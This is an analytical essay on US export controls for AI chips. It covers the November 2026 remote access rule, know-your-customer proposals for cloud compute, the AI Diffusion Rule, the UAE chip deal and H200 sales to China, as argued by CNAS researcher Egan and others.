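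The Act gives BIS authority and leaves the agency to write the rules. In practice, cloud companies would have to check who their customers are in order to refuse prohibited ones. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, advises companies to expect more due diligence, customer verification and records of individual transactions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also expects the Act to require more KYC-style checks.

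Cloud companies object to the cost and lost business, a concern Heim and Egan took seriously. This objection is stronger against checks on every foreign account than against a scheme for a few very large customers. An act that leaves the details to BIS could lead to either approach.

Civil-liberties critics worry about government surveillance of private computing. Egan replies that customer checks would not reveal what anyone does in the cloud, and that banks collect similar information without putting their customers' finances under surveillance. She is right that the checks would not reveal the content of files and programs. The comparison with banks is less reassuring, because banks do report suspicious transactions to the government, usually without the customer's knowledge. The records in Trump's 2021 order also go well beyond identity. They include a log of every login, which shows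 when and where a person works and could expose a journalist or dissident who rents a server abroad. A high compute threshold would protect such people because they would never reach it.

The same article uses a Chinese example to show why checks are needed. Reuters found in procurement documents that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) to use Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. Even at the low price of $3 an hour, that buys fewer than 10,000 chip-hours, enough for less than 0.2 percent of the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the earlier illustration. A check on every foreign customer might have caught the university, but Egan and Heim's full checks would not have, and the two would have considered a job of that size too small to matter.

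### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS added customer checks to one rule in January 2026, before the Senate acted, when it began considering applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau case by case. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized users from accessing them remotely. It also requires the applicant to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. These checks apply only to chips sold under such licenses.

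The November rule is much broader. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop Chinese and other restricted customers from using data centers in third countries, and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. It is unusual for other agencies to write a BIS rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen it happen.

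Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule. Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, sends it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country must consider where it will end up. They need a license if they know it will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries count if their ultimate parent is headquartered there. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by deliberately not checking.

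Compute is significant above 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of chip speed. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip works twice as fast at half the bit length. The threshold is equivalent to 758.3 H100s, so a data center can provide up to 758 of them to these companies without a license.

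The rule adds together "linked" data centers, meaning those connected so that they share resources and work as a unit, so operators cannot avoid the limit simply by using several buildings. It also covers changes of use. If a Malaysian operator buys 2,000 H100s for local banks and later wants to rent them to a Chinese company, it must first get a license, even if someone else originally imported the chips. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days from November 19, 2026, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

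### Comparing the rule with the 2023 scheme

| | Egan and Heim's scheme (2023) | Proposed customer rule (2024) | Remote access rule (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Compute providers | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Anyone exporting the chips or transferring them abroad |
| Threshold | Total FLOP, initially about GPT-4's training compute | None for identity checks; large AI training for reports | 12,000,000 TPP |
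| Customers covered | All nationalities | Foreign customers | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in listed countries |
| Main duty | Verify customers and report high-risk ones | Verify customers and report large training runs | Obtain a license |
| Data centers in the United States | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Status | Proposal | Not final by June 2026 | In force since November 19, 2026 |

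The 2026 threshold is based on computing speed, while the 2023 threshold is based on total computation. A customer using 758 H100s at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed would need more than two years to perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2026 limit is therefore far stricter for Chinese customers. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H100. The training took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the level Egan and Heim suggested. If DeepSeek had rented those chips in Malaysia under the 2026 rule, the operator would have needed a license.

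A speed limit also covers inference, which the 2023 scheme left out, because the limit is the same whether the chips are training a model or running one. It is easier to apply in advance too, since a supplier can count chips before shipping them, but nobody can know then how much work they will eventually do.

A Chinese developer could still split the work by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies and connecting them over the internet with the training methods that Kryś and colleagues describe. It would have 7,000 chips, but every operator would be under the limit. The rule's definition of linked data centers includes digital links, so BIS might argue that the customer had joined the ten sites into one. But it would be hard to prove that a chip supplier knew about the arrangement unless the operators compared their customer lists, as Egan and Heim recommended.

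The headquarters test is simple and leaves a supplier little room for judgment. Egan and Heim's risk profile also covers ownership, funding and data flows. A Singaporean company with no parent company, but with a Chinese defense contractor holding 30 percent of it, would pass the headquarters test but be a clear candidate for a report under the 2023 scheme. A Chinese retailer forecasting its sales would fail the headquarters test if it used enough chips, although it might be harmless. The 2026 rule does exempt some commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos.

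The rule's license requirement does not itself specify how cloud companies must verify customers, and it does not make them report large training runs. It encourages checks indirectly, because a supplier who ignores signs that a customer is Chinese risks a violation. Morrison Foerster advises data center operators to review their customer due diligence for this reason. BIS could go further by making verification a condition of each license, as it did in January for chips sold to China. Even then, it would learn mainly about operators who applied for licenses, while Egan and Heim wanted the government to see everyone working at the frontier of AI.

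The largest gap is inside the United States. A chip that Nvidia sells to a data center in Virginia never leaves the country, and renting it to a Chinese company still does not count as an export. The rule therefore restricts a Malaysian data center more than an American one serving the same customer. This makes sense if the aim is to keep chips where Washington can easily reach them, and Egan and Heim valued the control that American cloud companies give the government. But they wanted those companies to check and report their largest customers in return, and no US rule yet requires this. The Remote Access Security Act would allow BIS to regulate access to chips in Virginia too.

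CNAS credits its analysis of the rule, *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule*, to Michelle Nie Duncan alone, so it should not be taken as Egan's opinion. Egan's 2023 comment gives grounds for both supporting and criticizing the rule. The rule closes a gap that she and Heim had identified, and it still allows smaller Chinese customers to rent American chips. It also starts with a customer's country, which they had hoped to avoid until the government knew more about who was using the compute and why.

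The 2026 rule also does not address the public-safety half of the 2023 proposal. If a French or American laboratory rented 100,000 chips to train the world's most capable model, the rule would not require anyone to notify the US government.

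## Her positions on chip exports and the spread of US AI abroad

The regulation that limited remote access in November 2026 also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's attempt to control how many advanced AI chips each country could buy. Egan thought the rule relied too heavily on restrictions, but she wanted to save much of it. She proposed keeping the largest AI data centers in the United States and its closest allies, selling smaller amounts of compute to most other countries, and denying China advanced chips.

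### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the rule in January 2025, days before Biden left office. It was meant to stop China from getting chips through third countries, and to stop any other country from importing enough to overtake the United States.

The rule placed countries in three tiers. The closest US allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other adversaries could buy none. Most countries, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Singapore and Poland, were in the middle tier, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies there could buy small quantities without a license. To get more, they had to meet US security standards and give up Chinese technology, and the rule capped how many chips could go to each country. American companies could build data centers abroad if they met the security standards and kept most of their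 AI compute in the US. The rule also restricted exports of model weights for the first time and required cloud companies to stop Chinese customers from training frontier models on rented chips.

Several governments in the middle tier were angry. Poland's deputy prime minister called the rule "incomprehensible," and Israel convened an emergency panel. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Egan and others have called this a rescission, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster describes lasting confusion about which parts still applied.

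The November 2026 repeal removed several license exceptions and the controls on model weights. BIS kept its worldwide controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. It also restored older license requirements for certain groups of countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Sales to American-owned companies in those five countries need no license if the exporter reports them.

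### The five objectives

In April 2025, while the Trump administration was still deciding what to do with the rule, Egan and Spencer Michaels set out what it should preserve in CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025). They warned that even a short pause in controls could let buyers stockpile and smuggle chips. Their objectives were:

1. Keep policy focused on compute, the most defensible American advantage.
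2. Stop chip smuggling to China through better enforcement.
3. Prevent competitors from overtaking the United States, by keeping "cap-like" limits on the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, while letting small orders of chips flow easily.
4. Stop adversaries from training frontier models through the cloud. The government should keep the protections for model weights or, failing that, require know-your-customer checks for frontier amounts of compute as a condition of export licenses.
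5. Develop and promote American AI abroad.

The fourth objective applies the 2023 scheme to overseas data centers. It is stricter toward China than her 2023 position with Heim because it covers adversaries in general, not only companies on the Entity List.

### Why she considers compute the best lever

In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) develops these objectives into a strategy. "Compute is the most effective U.S. lever to shape the global AI landscape," she said in the CNAS press release (2025). Know-how spreads easily, but very few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia has about 90 percent of the market for data center AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips for American firms, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Four American companies hold 66 percent of the world cloud market.

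DeepSeek seemed to weaken this case. In early 2025, the Chinese company roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model about four months after o1's release, using much less compute than comparable Western models. Egan responds that the compute used to train notable models doubles about every five and a half months, while the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. After two years, the newest models would need roughly 20 times as much compute, but matching a two-year-old model would take only an eighth of the original amount. Catching up to earlier models therefore takes much less compute than building the most advanced ones. Having more chips also lets a country run more copies of a model and its researchers try more experiments, which helps them build the next model.

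This is good evidence that chips limit what a country can do with AI. It is weaker evidence that selling chips lets Washington set the rules for their use. Egan supports that claim with comparisons. In 2012 the United States used its influence over the SWIFT financial messaging system to cut off Iranian banks. Huawei still supplied 30 percent of the world's telecommunications equipment after years of American warnings, which suggests that countries rarely replace infrastructure they already have. But using such power also gives other countries a reason to escape it. Egan reports that the European Union hopes to mobilize about $230 billion for AI, including its own large data centers, partly because it fears depending on foreign suppliers.

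### Partners and conditions

Egan chooses six partners for different reasons. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have the money and energy to rival American compute. India and Brazil are large economies with AI ambitions that China might draw closer to itself. Australia and the United Kingdom are trusted enough to host frontier training if the United States runs short of electricity, and she cites Pine Gap, the joint intelligence base in central Australia, as a precedent. BIS has since put Brazil on its new license list, a major departure from her plan, although she too wanted controls on large shipments there.

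In CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), Egan and three colleagues argued for moving quickly because Alibaba and Huawei were already marketing "AI in a box," a package of chips, cloud services and models for less technically sophisticated markets.

Egan supported the largest deal of this kind, which the Trump administration announced with the UAE in May 2025. It includes a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and reportedly lets the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year through 2027. American companies operating in the UAE would get 80 percent of them, and the Emirati company G42 would get the rest. G42 must build a facility in the United States for each equivalent one it builds in the UAE. The security terms were secret when Egan wrote, so she listed what they should contain.

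Strong physical security and cybersecurity come first, because a thief who copied a model's weights from Abu Dhabi would not need the chips. The operator must also know its customers. Suppose a new Emirati company asks G42 for 20,000 chips as fast as the H100 for four months. At 40 percent of peak speed, they would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly four times GPT-4's training compute. G42 would have to find out who owned the company and turn it away if it was a front for a Chinese laboratory. Finally, inspectors or technical devices must confirm that the chips are still in Abu Dhabi. Egan favors chips that can report their own location, though she said the technology needed more testing.

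G42 is an awkward choice to carry out the customer checks. It agreed to sell its Chinese investments to win American approval for an earlier deal with Microsoft, but the investments reportedly went to a fund controlled by its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed. American companies would run most of the chips and must obey US law, so the conditions would be easier to enforce on those chips.

The scale of the UAE deal is harder to reconcile with Egan's plan to keep frontier AI development in the United States. G42's share is 100,000 chips a year, so in two years it would have 200,000, as many as the cluster that trained Grok 4, then the most compute-intensive model known. The full campus would have five gigawatts of power, enough to train a leading model in 2030 according to one estimate in her report. In April, she and Michaels had asked for cap-like limits on the UAE. In July, she asked for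 safeguards to keep the UAE from overtaking the United States but gave no number.

Egan thinks strict conditions would not drive the Gulf states to China, because China cannot make enough advanced chips for itself. Her argument depends on export controls continuing to hold China back, and she accepts that Washington would have to reconsider if Chinese supply improved.

### What the Nvidia affair shows about enforcement

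Investigators are examining whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, diverted Nvidia chips to China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes how little could be learned about the company from its Singapore address. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a new Singaporean entity became its owner. Megaspeed had no customers or experience and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on chips. Sellers shipped the chips without a license because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

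Egan and Heim's 2023 warning signs, which include unclear funding and unusually large requests for compute, would have fit Megaspeed well. But after Nvidia reportedly put the company on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, other Nvidia customers went on supplying it. A manufacturer's check therefore fails if resellers don't make it too. The case supports Egan's requests for location verification and more money for BIS, whose enforcement budget was $57 million in a year when smugglers moved an estimated 140,000 chips into China. It also counts against relying on companies to police sales they profit from, and her customer checks rely on them to do that.

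Castro (2026) argues in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* for targeted enforcement because sweeping new restrictions could weaken American chipmakers and benefit their Chinese competitors. Egan's enforcement proposals are largely consistent with that argument, but her opposition to selling advanced chips to China is not.

### Chip sales to China

In August 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell certain AI chips to China, including Nvidia's H20, in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. In September, Egan argued that such sales would speed up China's AI progress while the country expanded its own chip production.

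The administration went further in January 2026, when BIS's new case-by-case reviews made it possible to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. The government arranged to collect 25 percent through an import tariff, since the chips must pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. Sales of each chip to China could not exceed half of its US sales.

Egan and James Sanders worked out what that limit meant in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). They estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85 percent of them to US customers. Half of those US sales is 850,000 chips, and including AMD's comparable chip raises the total to almost 900,000. They expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026, so the permitted imports could more than triple China's new supply of compute that year. The production figure is an average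 of two uncertain forecasts, but even if it were somewhat too low, the permitted imports would still be very large.

They also considered the rule's safeguards almost unenforceable. Once in China, chips can move between companies, and military users can reach them through the cloud. The rule relies on Chinese companies to screen those users, but Chinese law requires the companies to assist the military and security services. In a January interview with the broadcaster TaiwanPlus, Egan called preventing military use "virtually impossible," as CNAS's *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage* (2026) reports. Her analysis with Sanders uses the same phrase more narrowly, about remote access by prohibited users. The narrower claim has better support, because location tracking could at least help expose chips physically moved to a military site. Both claims also show a limit of her 2023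 scheme, which works only if the compute provider answers to the government that wants the checks.

Few of these sales seem to have taken place. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the United States had approved some purchases, but Chinese authorities had not let domestic AI companies make them. The figure of 900,000 therefore measures what Washington was willing to permit.

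### How the chip shortage changes the case

In May 2026 Sanders, Egan and Rory Madigan added a new objection in CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*. They found that chip production had replaced electricity as the main limit on new AI compute. TSMC's chief executive had put demand at about three times the company's advanced capacity, and its newest production lines were fully booked through 2028. A new factory takes two to four years to build. Memory was also scarce, and some prices rose more than 600 percent in 2025. Manufacturers had cut investment in 2023 and 2024, partly because they remembered overbuilding after the pandemic.

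Much of this evidence comes from executives, who have reasons to advertise strong demand. Rental prices are more independent evidence. An Nvidia H100 from 2023 cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years earlier, although computing hardware normally gets cheaper with age.

Selling chips to China helps China and earns money for an American company. In a shortage, it also leaves another customer without chips, and refusing the sale costs the seller little because someone else is waiting to buy. In March 2026, for example, with its H200 sales to China stalled, Nvidia moved manufacturing capacity to its next generation of chips, which American companies had already ordered.

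The authors call the allocation of chips "zero-sum," which is a little too simple. The H200 and Nvidia's newest chips use different TSMC processes, so giving up one H200 does not yield exactly one newer chip, but the two do compete for memory and packaging.

Exports to allies also use up scarce chips. The authors defend them because American firms run most of the data centers involved and can use the compute for their own customers and research. This reasoning applies to 80 percent of the chips in the Abu Dhabi deal but not to G42's share, and the authors want democracies to have priority over authoritarian states such as the UAE.

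### Dependence on American technology

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on the United States. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a software platform the company has refined for nearly two decades, and a laboratory that has built its programs on it must do a lot of work to switch. Supporters say that if Chinese laboratories keep buying from Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers will lose the customers and revenue they need to catch up. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, calls this a "reassuring story" and considers the relaxation of controls worrying.

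In the Just Security article *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, Egan accepts that Nvidia's CUDA software creates some lock-in. But she compares chips to generators, because the manufacturer doesn't control what the owner powers with them and the owner can later replace them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both moved much of their work from Nvidia to other chips without political pressure. Chinese laboratories do face such pressure, and DeepSeek was already adapting its software to run models on Chinese hardware.

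The American examples show that developers can overcome the software barrier, but not that China can make enough good chips to replace Nvidia's, because Anthropic and Google switched to other advanced American designs. It is more telling that Beijing discouraged H200 purchases. Egan and Sanders noted that the uncertainty helped domestic producers such as Huawei grow. Chinese officials thus also seem to believe that imports would hold back their own industry, so they are unlikely to let American sales do so.

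Egan had made the dependence argument before, writing with Heim in 2023 that easy access to American compute could make AI developers more reliant on American software "like NVIDIA's" and less inclined to develop their own. They were defending cloud access, and she still thinks that renting leaves Washington more control than exporting. On software, however, her 2023 and 2025 positions conflict. A developer writes the same CUDA code for a rented chip as for one it owns, so if that code does little to keep buyers dependent on American technology, the same is true of renters.

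Her writing from the summer of 2025 contains a similar conflict. In July she argued that the cost of replacing chips and data centers would tie countries to their supplier for decades, and in September that China could replace American chips with others. Both can be true if switching is easier for some buyers than for others. China has a chip industry and a government determined to use it, while most countries have neither. But India, Brazil and the European Union also want more independence, so American exports may tie them less firmly than she hopes.

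Her preference for renting compute to China rather than selling it chips also needs a limit. She wrote in September that what ultimately matters is how much computing power China can marshal, and rented chips add to that total for as long as the rental lasts. During a shortage, renting chips to China also leaves fewer for American customers. Her two views are consistent only if Chinese customers can rent modest amounts of compute, but not enough to train a frontier model, which is the policy she and Michaels had recommended in April.
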